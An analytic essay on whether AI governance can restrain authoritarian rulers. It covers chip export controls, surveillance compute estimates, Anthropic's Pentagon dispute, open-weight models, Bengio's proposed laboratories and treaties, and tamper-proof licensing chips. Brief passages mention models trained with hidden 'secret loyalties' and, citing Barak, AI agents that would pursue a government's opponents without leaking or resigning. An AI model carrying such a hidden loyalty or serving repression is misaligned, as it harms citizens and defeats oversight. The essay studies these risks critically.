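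The rule of 19 November 2026 restricts the renting of chips over the internet, which had let Chinese companies that could not import chips use them in data centres in countries such as Malaysia. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 760 H100s, to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do so have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most chip exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass the chips on. Treasury and National Security Council officials directed the drafting, another sign that human rights in China were not the main concern.

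Smugglers get around these controls. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. In December 2025 American prosecutors described a single network that had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Export controls on chips seem to slow Chinese developers down. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Chinese companies may exaggerate the harm because they would like the controls to end, but they almost certainly want more chips than they can get.

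### How much computing does surveillance need?

A government that wants to watch its people needs far fewer chips than a company that wants to train a frontier model. If a model read 10,000 words a day from everyone in China, it would process about 18 trillion tokens a day. A language model performs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it reads. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the small Llama model in the persuasion experiments, the total would be:

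2 × 8 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²³ operations a day

An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second on the 16-bit numbers that such models commonly use. If each chip ran at 40 per cent of that speed in practice, about 8,400 of them could keep up.

| | H100s or similar chips |
|---|---|
| Reading everything from Iran's 90 million people | 540 |
| Threshold in the rule of November 2026 | 760 |
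| Reading everything from China's 1.4 billion people | 8,400 |
| Lowest estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 | 10,000 |
| The company xAI's Colossus data centre when it opened in 2024 | 100,000 |

Reading every message sent in China over a year would take about 10²⁶ operations, as many as developers have used to train some very large models. Training a model in a few months requires tens of thousands of fast chips in constant communication, but a security service can process each message separately, so it can use older chips and spread the work over many small data centres. Face recognition takes even less computation, and many cameras do part of it on a built-in chip far too weak for the controls to cover.

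China also makes its own AI chips. The American official in charge of export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 that year, which he meant as evidence that the controls were working. That is not many for training frontier models, but it is more than enough for reading a population's messages, even if each chip did only a quarter as much work as an H100.

Chip controls therefore offer almost no protection against mass surveillance. They may do more against the danger described in the third premise of Bengio's argument, that AI will reduce rulers' need for human cooperation. To replace hundreds of thousands of officials, a ruler would need a very capable model, which someone would first have to train, and enough chips to run it all day in place of each official. If the controls delay Chinese developers by a year or two, they delay this kind of replacement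 by about as long, at least for rulers who depend on Chinese AI.

### What AI companies forbid

AI companies set their own terms for customers, including governments. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits tracking a person's location, emotional state or communications without consent, and identifying material for a government to censor, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump's America*. Gizmodo adds that the policy frustrated American agencies such as the FBI and the Secret Service. But a clause reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* lets Anthropic agree on different terms with a government customer if it considers the safeguards adequate. ConductAtlas objects that Anthropic alone judges what is adequate.

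Anthropic also refuses some customers. In September 2025 it tightened its limits on sales to companies controlled from places such as China, even those incorporated elsewhere. It argued in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) that the law in such places can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services.

A company can enforce such terms only if it can see what its customers are doing. The Chinese police user who was polishing reports on covert operations typed them into ChatGPT, which is how OpenAI found him. A supplier usually sees much less on a classified military network, so it has to rely on the contract.

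### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Anthropic and the US Department of Defense disagreed over the wording of such a contract. The department wanted to allow every lawful use, while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained why he thought the law was not enough in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Each record the government can buy without a warrant reveals little, but AI can automatically combine such records into a full picture of anyone's life, for a whole population. Amodei supported using Claude for lawful foreign intelligence, so the exception would have protected only people in the United States.

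Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell replied that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. If so, the exception would not have stopped the department from doing anything it wanted. The department's supporters objected to a supplier setting any conditions. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war. It adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage.

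On 27 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to designate Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers that might expose the government to spying or sabotage. The department then cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred other contractors from using the company as a subcontractor, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Anthropic told the court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It filed two lawsuits on 9 March, one for each law the department had relied on.

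Anthropic has won one case and so far lost the other. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and in August she ruled that they violated administrative law and Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier, MeriTalk reports. In Washington, a federal appeals court ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon had reasonably feared Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from doing work the Pentagon considered authorised and necessary. The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and excluding it from defence work, according to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*.

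On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had apparently not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would probably agree to rehear it, because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

The department found another supplier without waiting for the courts. The day after Hegseth's order, OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026). Critics found its limits on surveillance vague, and within days OpenAI announced stricter wording. The new terms rule out domestic surveillance of Americans, including with data bought from commercial brokers, and bar intelligence agencies such as the NSA from using the models without a new agreement. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's confused statements that week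 only raised more doubts about how far it would go for the government. Still, the written terms include much of what the department had punished Anthropic for requesting.

Two parties that negotiate terms in private can also change them without public notice. The digital rights group EFF, which supported Anthropic in court, complains in *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) that Americans' privacy now depends on the whims of companies because Congress has failed to pass a law. The America First Policy Institute would presumably agree that a company should not make the final decision, but the two groups disagree about whether Congress should restrict the executive or leave it free to decide. In the meantime, a government that does not like one company's terms can go to a competitor.

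### Models that anyone can run

A government that downloads an open-weight model does not need the supplier's continuing permission to use it. Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to the Chinese army had built a military chatbot from one of them. Meta could call this unauthorised, but it could not switch the model off. OpenAI has also presented evidence that Chinese police teams experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, which are also open-weight. A company's terms may stop an official who uses ChatGPT for convenience, but they won't stop an agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers.

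Export controls on software have the same weakness, since anyone can also download good face-recognition programs. The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of some very powerful models, but the November 2026 rule abolished that category. Controls on cameras and chips are more effective because hardware can't be downloaded.

Controls on exports, chips and services have the least effect on China's government, which has the largest surveillance system, because Chinese companies make the cameras, the chips and the models. Those companies are also unlikely to refuse their own government, since a 2017 law obliges Chinese organisations to support intelligence work. Western controls could matter more to smaller authoritarian governments without such an industry, but those governments can usually buy from China or use the open-weight models that Chinese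 companies publish.

Bengio would stop developers from releasing the weights of very capable models. In his July 2024 post he accepted that open-source software and open science had brought great benefits, and that openness was still beneficial for most current AI, but he worried about future models that could do serious harm. A developer cannot recall published weights, and a user can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Bengio thought public authorities should decide whether a release was safe enough, because a company's chief executive has no right to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

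The best-known opponent of this view is Yann LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released the Llama models. He argues that people will soon get most of their information through AI assistants, and that whoever controls the assistants will influence what everyone believes. If only a few companies in the United States and China are allowed to build them, those companies and their governments will have the kind of power that Bengio fears. With open models, a newspaper, a university or a small country can build its own assistant.

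Bengio's proposal comes too late to address surveillance, because an 8-billion-parameter model can do much of the reading that surveillance requires, and thousands of people already have copies. The proposal would matter more for models that could replace officials or engineers. If a ruler could download such a model instead of renting it, the supplier could no longer cut him off, and his own engineers could at least test it for secret loyalties and retrain it.

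LeCun's argument is weak where a dictatorship already exists. The government there has the data centres and the police, and can punish people for running a model it has banned. His argument is much stronger for a democracy in decline. The Pentagon was able to put enormous pressure on Anthropic because it was dealing with one company that had contracts to lose. A president who wanted chatbots to stop criticising him could threaten three or four companies in the same way, but would find it very hard to remove an open model from millions of private computers.

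## Bengio's proposals: oversight of developers, public laboratories and treaties

Bengio wants governments to have far more power over AI companies, although he also fears what governments may do with AI. He tries to resolve this conflict by dividing the power among regulators, independent laboratories and several countries. In September 2026 he told AFP that AI "must be governed through institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", according to The Korea Times. He had worked out most of the details of his proposals in 2023 and 2024, mainly with rogue AI in mind, so any estimate of how well they would restrain a government that wants to dominate its own people is partly guesswork.

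### Inspecting the developers

Bengio (2023) told a US Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that governments could influence who has access to powerful AI, whether it acts as intended, how intellectually capable it is, and how much it can do in the world. He asked for licences for companies and people who work with highly capable systems, a register of every AI trained with more than a set amount of computing, and independent audits. He wanted criminal law to restrict or prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities.

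Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) added detail to this plan in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which the journal *Science* published in May 2024. Its 25 authors include the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and four researchers at Chinese universities. They want outside auditors to have on-site access from the start of a model's development, including "white-box" access, which lets them examine its inner workings as well as its answers. Before taking a risky step, a developer would have to present a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the risks stay within limits set by the government. Stricter requirements would apply automatically once AI reached certain capabilities. For the most capable systems, Bengio and his colleagues want governments to be ready to license development, restrict AI's autonomy in important social roles, or stop the work altogether.

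Some of these measures would hinder a leader who conspired with a developer. An auditor who can examine a model throughout its training has a better chance of finding a secret loyalty than one who sees only the finished model. Legal protection for whistleblowers would help an engineer who had been told to build in such a loyalty. If the law kept AI from making certain decisions alone, a ruler would still need officials to make them, and some might refuse. Bengio also told the Senate that companies should label AI-generated content. This rule would expose a finance ministry's hidden chatbot if the ministry complied.

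Bengio and colleagues want developers to be liable for harm that they could reasonably have foreseen and prevented. The risk of being sued by victims might make a company more reluctant to help a security service, but liability is a weaker defence because a government that wants the company's help can also protect it from lawsuits. In 2008 the US Congress gave immunity to telephone companies that had helped the National Security Agency to wiretap people without warrants.

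Bengio and colleagues name "customized mass manipulation, and pervasive surveillance" among the dangers of AI in the hands of a few powerful actors, and they criticise existing rules for leaving out military systems. Yet nearly all their measures are for governments to use against developers. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, the centralisation of power was among the most severe risks. For most risks, the experts similarly gave the main responsibility to AI developers and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. A government that is itself centralising power would then be partly responsible for remedying the harm it causes.

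### What a hostile government could do with these powers

In his Senate testimony, Bengio proposed requiring everyone with a social media or email account to register in person with an ID, so that AI could not quickly take over large numbers of accounts. The rule would also make it harder for foreign governments to run false accounts. But it would let police identify anonymous critics, and a government could still issue false identities to its own propagandists. Chinese law has required internet companies to check users' real identities since 2017. South Korea had a similar rule for large websites until 2012, when its Constitutional Court struck it down for violating free speech.

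A government that grants licences can also threaten to withhold them. When the Trump administration wanted to punish Anthropic for refusing its terms, it had to use laws against untrustworthy suppliers, and it has had to defend that decision in two courts. If Anthropic had needed a licence to train its next model, officials could have delayed it and cited safety. The real motive would have been hard to prove in court, because judging whether a model is safe takes expertise and secret test results that the officials would control.

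In his 2024 essay for the Aspen Institute, Bengio went further, writing that governments needed "substantial visibility and control" over advanced AI. He thought outright nationalisation unlikely, but considered a partnership in which companies did frontier work under a "secured governmental umbrella" and also sold safe products. This would give a president more influence over the most capable AI than now.

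Bengio answers that the checks on government have to change too. In the same essay he called for new laws and institutions to stop any person, company or government from abusing superintelligence. These could take years to create, and a country that put AI development under government control before adding the safeguards would be exposed in the meantime. A legislature could reduce the danger by giving the licensing power to an agency whose leaders the president cannot dismiss, and by letting companies appeal to a court, but both protections depend on the institutions that an aspiring autocrat attacks first.

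### Does restricting access concentrate power?

Bengio has conceded that licensing could concentrate power. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works for OpenAI, developed this objection in a July 2026 blog post, *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* Barak observes that some safety measures tighten control over AI while others distribute it more widely. If only trusted parties can use the best models, terrorists will find it harder to get help with a bioweapon, but the trusted parties will gain an advantage over everyone else.

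Barak is particularly worried about an executive branch with AI agents that would not leak, blow the whistle or resign when told to pursue the government's opponents. Legislatures and courts have been slower to adopt AI, so they may be unable to keep up. He wants oversight bodies, journalists and ordinary citizens to have powerful AI of their own. An AI auditor could read every document in an archive, and a government could safely show it more secrets than it would show a person, because the AI's memory could be erased afterwards. Barak accepts narrow restrictions that address measurable risks. His employer profits from wide access to AI, though he writes that his opinions are his own and his argument does not depend on who makes it.

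Bengio had offered a partial answer in his Senate testimony, where he proposed that a substantial fraction of licensed organisations should have a duty to spread the benefits of AI, through public funding or a commitment to the global public good. This would do more to limit the concentration of wealth than of power, because a laboratory could give the world cheap medicines and still be the only organisation with a model good enough to plan a coup.

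The two positions can be partly reconciled, because people can use a model without having its weights. A parliamentary auditor or a newspaper needs only an account to search government contracts for signs of fraud. Bengio's approach could therefore keep the weights of dangerous models secret and still let watchdogs use the models. The law would have to prevent the government from closing the watchdogs' accounts or reading their questions, and the company would have to be willing to follow that law even if the president ordered it not to.

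### A network of public laboratories

Bengio proposed a group of laboratories that no single government or company could control. He described the idea in his 2023 essay *AI and Catastrophic Risk* and announced it on his blog as a "plan B" in case regulation failed (Bengio, in *Proposal for a Multilateral Network of Public Good AI Research Labs*). The laboratories would develop AI to defend humanity against rogue AI. They would be non-profit organisations in several democracies, independent of government but largely funded by it.

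An umbrella organisation would coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and perhaps pool computing resources and part of the funding. Each laboratory would pursue its own research but share its progress with the others, so that none could get far ahead. The rules would forbid them to use AI for military or economic dominance. Bengio thought that, when negotiating the funding, the members should jointly rule out any government's use of the work against its domestic opponents. The laboratories would share safe applications, for example in medicine, with universities and companies.

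The laboratories would keep their defensive methods secret so that a rogue AI or a criminal could not study them and look for ways around them. Secrecy makes sense against an outside attacker, but it makes abuse from within harder to notice. Journalists and voters could not check what a laboratory was doing for its country's security services, with which Bengio expects it to cooperate closely. Other laboratories would be the main check on it, and they would need the right to inspect it as well as to receive whatever it chose to send them.

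Bengio compares such an organisation to CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN's founding convention bars work for military purposes, as his rules would, but it also requires CERN to publish its results. He calls CERN non-governmental, but delegates of its member states sit on its governing council. Those states have rarely had reason to fight over CERN, because particle physics gives no government power over its people. Member states would have much more to gain from controlling a laboratory with the world's most capable AI.

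### How far LawZero resembles the plan

Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with about US$30 million from private donors. By August it had raised more than US$35 million, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Its backers include Coefficient Giving and the Future of Life Institute, two funders concerned with existential risk, as Goldman reported. In September 2026 Canada and Germany promised it up to 300 million Canadian dollars (about US$216 million), according to LawZero (2026). The full amount would be about six times what LawZero had raised privately by August 2025.

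LawZero has several features of the laboratories Bengio described in 2023. It is a non-profit with money from two democracies, and it will open an office in Berlin. It chose to be a non-profit to insulate itself from market and government pressures, according to Soltys (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*. But LawZero is one organisation with one board, so a second office does not provide the rival research and separate control that Bengio wanted from several laboratories. A Canadian government that took over the headquarters and its computers would control most of its important resources.

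Both governments also have national reasons for paying. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said that the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and ensure that the next generation of AI was built "on Canadian terms". The companies Hypertec and 5C will supply LawZero with dedicated computing infrastructure in Canada. The two governments had discussed working with LawZero in February, when they formed an alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology and gain a shared economic benefit (Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). Bengio wanted to protect the laboratories from this kind of national interest, although it falls short of the military or economic dominance that he would forbid.

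Commercial support could create conflicts too. Nvidia, which profits when companies race to build bigger models, donated computing resources to LawZero in July (LawZero, 2026). A single gift does not give Nvidia control. The public money makes LawZero less dependent on such gifts but more dependent on governments that may want something in return.

In January, LawZero (2026) announced the first members of its board, which is supposed to protect the mission. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it, and the others are Bengio, Yuval Noah Harari, the former California judge Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, Mila's chief executive Valérie Pisano and the former Rolls-Royce chief executive John Rose. Stefan Löfven, a former prime minister of Sweden, joined a separate advisory council. These people have the experience and reputations to resist a minister in public. However, their stated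 priorities for the year included fundraising and a strategy for obtaining computing power, so they may have to refuse favours to governments they are asking for money.

### A treaty that dictators might sign

A coalition of democracies would leave out China and Russia, whose people already live under the kind of rule Bengio warns about. He therefore proposes different agreements for different groups of countries. Democracies would run the laboratories, while a body representing the whole world would set safety standards for all countries, democratic or not. In his Senate testimony he proposed a treaty and a UN agency similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. National regulators would enforce minimum standards, and trade barriers would pressure countries that did not comply.

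Bengio called the Universal Declaration of Human Rights a good starting point, but thought that safety against rogue AI justified a worldwide treaty even though countries have different values. Dictators have a reason to accept a treaty on rogue AI, since they do not want to lose control of AI either, but that reason does not extend to accepting inspectors who examine how they treat dissidents. A treaty that China and Russia would sign is therefore likely to cover loss of control but not domestic repression.

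Such a treaty would still be worth having, but it would do little for people in a dictatorship. The IAEA inspected Iran's nuclear sites for decades, and this did not protect the demonstrators whom the regime shot in January 2026. A treaty on AI could protect people in other countries if it kept a dictator's country from gaining a large enough lead in AI for him to impose his rule on them.

### How a chip could check compliance

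Countries will not sign such a treaty unless they can tell whether the others are obeying it. Bengio wrote in 2024 that nuclear treaties became possible because of procedures and technology for verification, the means by which parties check one another's compliance, and that AI had no reliable equivalent. He suggested putting the checks into the chips themselves. For this he cited Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Interim Report*, who call their proposed devices flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. A shorter *Memo* (2024) on Bengio's website describes how one would work:

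1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip in a protective case with a small second processor.
2. Every program has to pass through the second processor before the AI chip can run it.
3. The second processor checks the program against the current rules. It might count the calculations, check the date or look for a valid licence.
4. It exchanges authenticated messages with its counterparts on other chips, so that nobody can hide a large job by dividing it among them.
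5. If the job breaks a rule, the processor refuses to run it.
6. Sensors watch for anyone opening the case. If they detect tampering, the device permanently disables itself, perhaps by burning its circuits with a tiny incendiary charge.

The processor could also prove to outsiders that a job had obeyed the rules without showing them the data or the model. New rules would arrive as software updates, so nobody would have to replace the chips when a treaty changed. Each update would need digital signatures from several parties, and licences would expire unless those parties renewed them.

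Suppose a treaty forbids anyone to train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations without a licence. If 100,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100 each performed 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second, they would reach the limit in:

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 million seconds ≈ 29 days

The processors would then stop the training until the licence arrived. But mass surveillance consists of many small, separate jobs, so a limit on job size would never detect it.

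The rules could in principle prohibit surveillance directly. The processor would then have to distinguish a program reading private messages for a security service from, say, one filtering spam for an email company. The calculations are almost the same, so the processor would need data on who was running the program and why. A device that collected this data about every user would itself be a powerful surveillance tool.

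### Who holds the keys

Anyone who can sign the updates can decide what the chips may do. If *n* governments each hold a key and *k* signatures are needed to change the rules or renew a licence, an aspiring dictator would need to control *k* governments to impose new rules and *n* − *k* + 1 to block a renewal.

| Signatures required | Governments needed to impose a rule | Governments needed to block a renewal |
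|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 5 of 5 | 5 | 1 |

If one signature is enough, any member that turns authoritarian can license itself, and if all five must sign, that member can shut down everyone's chips by refusing. A majority rule avoids both problems but lets three governments act together against the other two, much as Wiblin feared when he asked Bengio about a coalition of ten or twenty.

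*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) discusses how countries that do not trust one another could still trust the chips. Each device could contain two security processors, one made by each rival bloc, and lock if their results differ. Each bloc might also build the protective cases for the other's chips, since it would want those cases to be hard to open. But neither could safely let the other build its only security processor, because a hidden flaw in the licence mechanism might let the other bloc restrict its chips. To limit abuse of the rules, Aarne and Petrie propose that designated approvers agree on changes and that a basic set of rules serve as a fallback and a bill of rights.

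Suspicion is already high. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in a chip made for the Chinese market, after American politicians had proposed that exported chips report their location. Nvidia denied that the chip had any. China is unlikely to accept a Western-designed device that can destroy its computers, and the United States would object just as strongly to a Chinese one.

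A dictator could also use the technology at home by requiring every powerful chip in the country to have such a processor and keeping all the keys. The chips would then not run an uncensored model, so opposition groups could no longer get around censorship by downloading one. The designers have tried to prevent this. David Dalrymple, a mathematician and computer scientist known as davidad, lists as one requirement that the hardware provide no covert channel for surveillance. The *Memo* also holds that checks on the chip would make a central register and location tracking unnecessary.

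Those protections belong to one design, and a government could copy the useful parts without them. Aarne and Petrie's later plan includes registers of chip factories, some chips and large data centres. The plan would probably exempt the graphics chips in home computers, which would leave citizens some freedom to run small models, but a dictator would not have to keep that exemption. The danger is smaller where the government already controls the data centres, as in China, because officials there can order the operators not to run a model. It is greater in a democracy, where the devices would give a future ruler a form of control he would otherwise have to build.

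### If a leader seizes a laboratory

Suppose five democracies have built Bengio's network of laboratories, and one of them elects a leader who wants its laboratory for himself. He could take it through an ordinary law, as Hungary's parliament did in 2019 when it removed the Academy of Sciences' research institutes from the academy's control. He could then appoint a loyal director and tell the staff to help his security service. Even if some of them resigned, he would have the laboratory's computers, its latest model and the secret defensive methods that all five laboratories have shared.

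The other four countries still have their own computers, staff and copies of the shared work. They can stop sending him new research, so his laboratory will probably fall behind. Bengio relies on this balance. He argued in his 2023 essay that if one democracy fell, the rest would have comparable AI power. They could defend themselves against cyberattacks or military threats, although they would have to change any defences whose weaknesses the captured laboratory knew.

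If the network also used flexHEG chips, its members could encrypt the model so that it ran only on those chips, and require three signatures every 30 days to renew the licences. The leader has one key, so the model would stop working within a month unless he defeated the hardware. But no such system protects a working laboratory today, and the other four governments would have to agree that his conduct justified letting the licences lapse. They might hesitate to act against someone who had won an election and changed the law by a parliamentary vote. The European Parliament began a procedure in 2018 that could have suspended Hungary's voting rights in the EU, but the member governments had not completed it when voters removed Orbán.

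Even if all these measures worked, the leader could still monitor his own people. In a country of 40 million, he could use an open-weight model running on about 240 ordinary H100s to read everything they wrote and said. Aarne and Petrie accept that small amounts of unregistered computing would probably escape their system, which they designed to govern the most powerful models. Other countries could offer his opponents uncensored chatbots, expose his propaganda and give refuge to researchers who left, but they could not stop his police from arresting people. Those people would still depend on judges who rule against him, officials who refuse to help him, and an election he cannot yet rig.

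The network would therefore be much better at preventing a worldwide dictatorship than a national one. A ruler with no lead over other countries cannot easily conquer them and still has to worry about foreign pressure.

### What governments have agreed so far

On 23 November 2026 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Bengio had asked for something similar at the Security Council two months earlier. The framework does not yet exist, so countries could still choose to include repression among the risks it covers.

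Two weeks before Guterres spoke, a smaller group signed the Paris Call, or Paris Declaration. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including France, Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom, Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. They promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, early warnings of serious incidents, and confidential channels for whistleblowers. Developers agreed to have ways to shut down their models, and policymakers recognised the need for clear liability rules. Much of this resembles what Bengio and colleagues recommended in *Science*.

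The signatories set no deadlines and no common limits on risk, and developers need support independent evaluation only "where appropriate". The French safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The declaration names cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as kinds of misuse, but does not mention surveillance, political repression or human rights. One of the nine countries is Bahrain, a monarchy that crushed mass protests in 2011 and made no domestic concessions by signing.

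Neither the United States nor China signed. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. A year later Trump dismissed warnings about AI risks as "hoaxes". Bengio's proposals depend heavily on the United States because the leading AI companies are American.

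China is more willing to discuss international rules and proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation in July 2025, but it insists that each country should decide how to govern AI at home. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion or interfere in other countries' internal affairs, which treats manipulation mainly as something foreigners do. Under such a principle, other countries could not object if a Chinese chatbot left out Tiananmen Square, although China could object if an American chatbot told Chinese citizens about it.

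Some UN texts do address what governments do to their own people. One is UNESCO's 2021 recommendation. Another is a General Assembly resolution of March 2024, proposed by the United States and co-sponsored by China, which calls on countries not to use AI systems that cannot comply with international human rights law. Neither text is binding or gives inspectors the right to enter a police data centre. Any stronger rule in Guterres's framework would need the consent of the governments it was meant to restrain, and by V-Dem's count autocracies now outnumber democracies.
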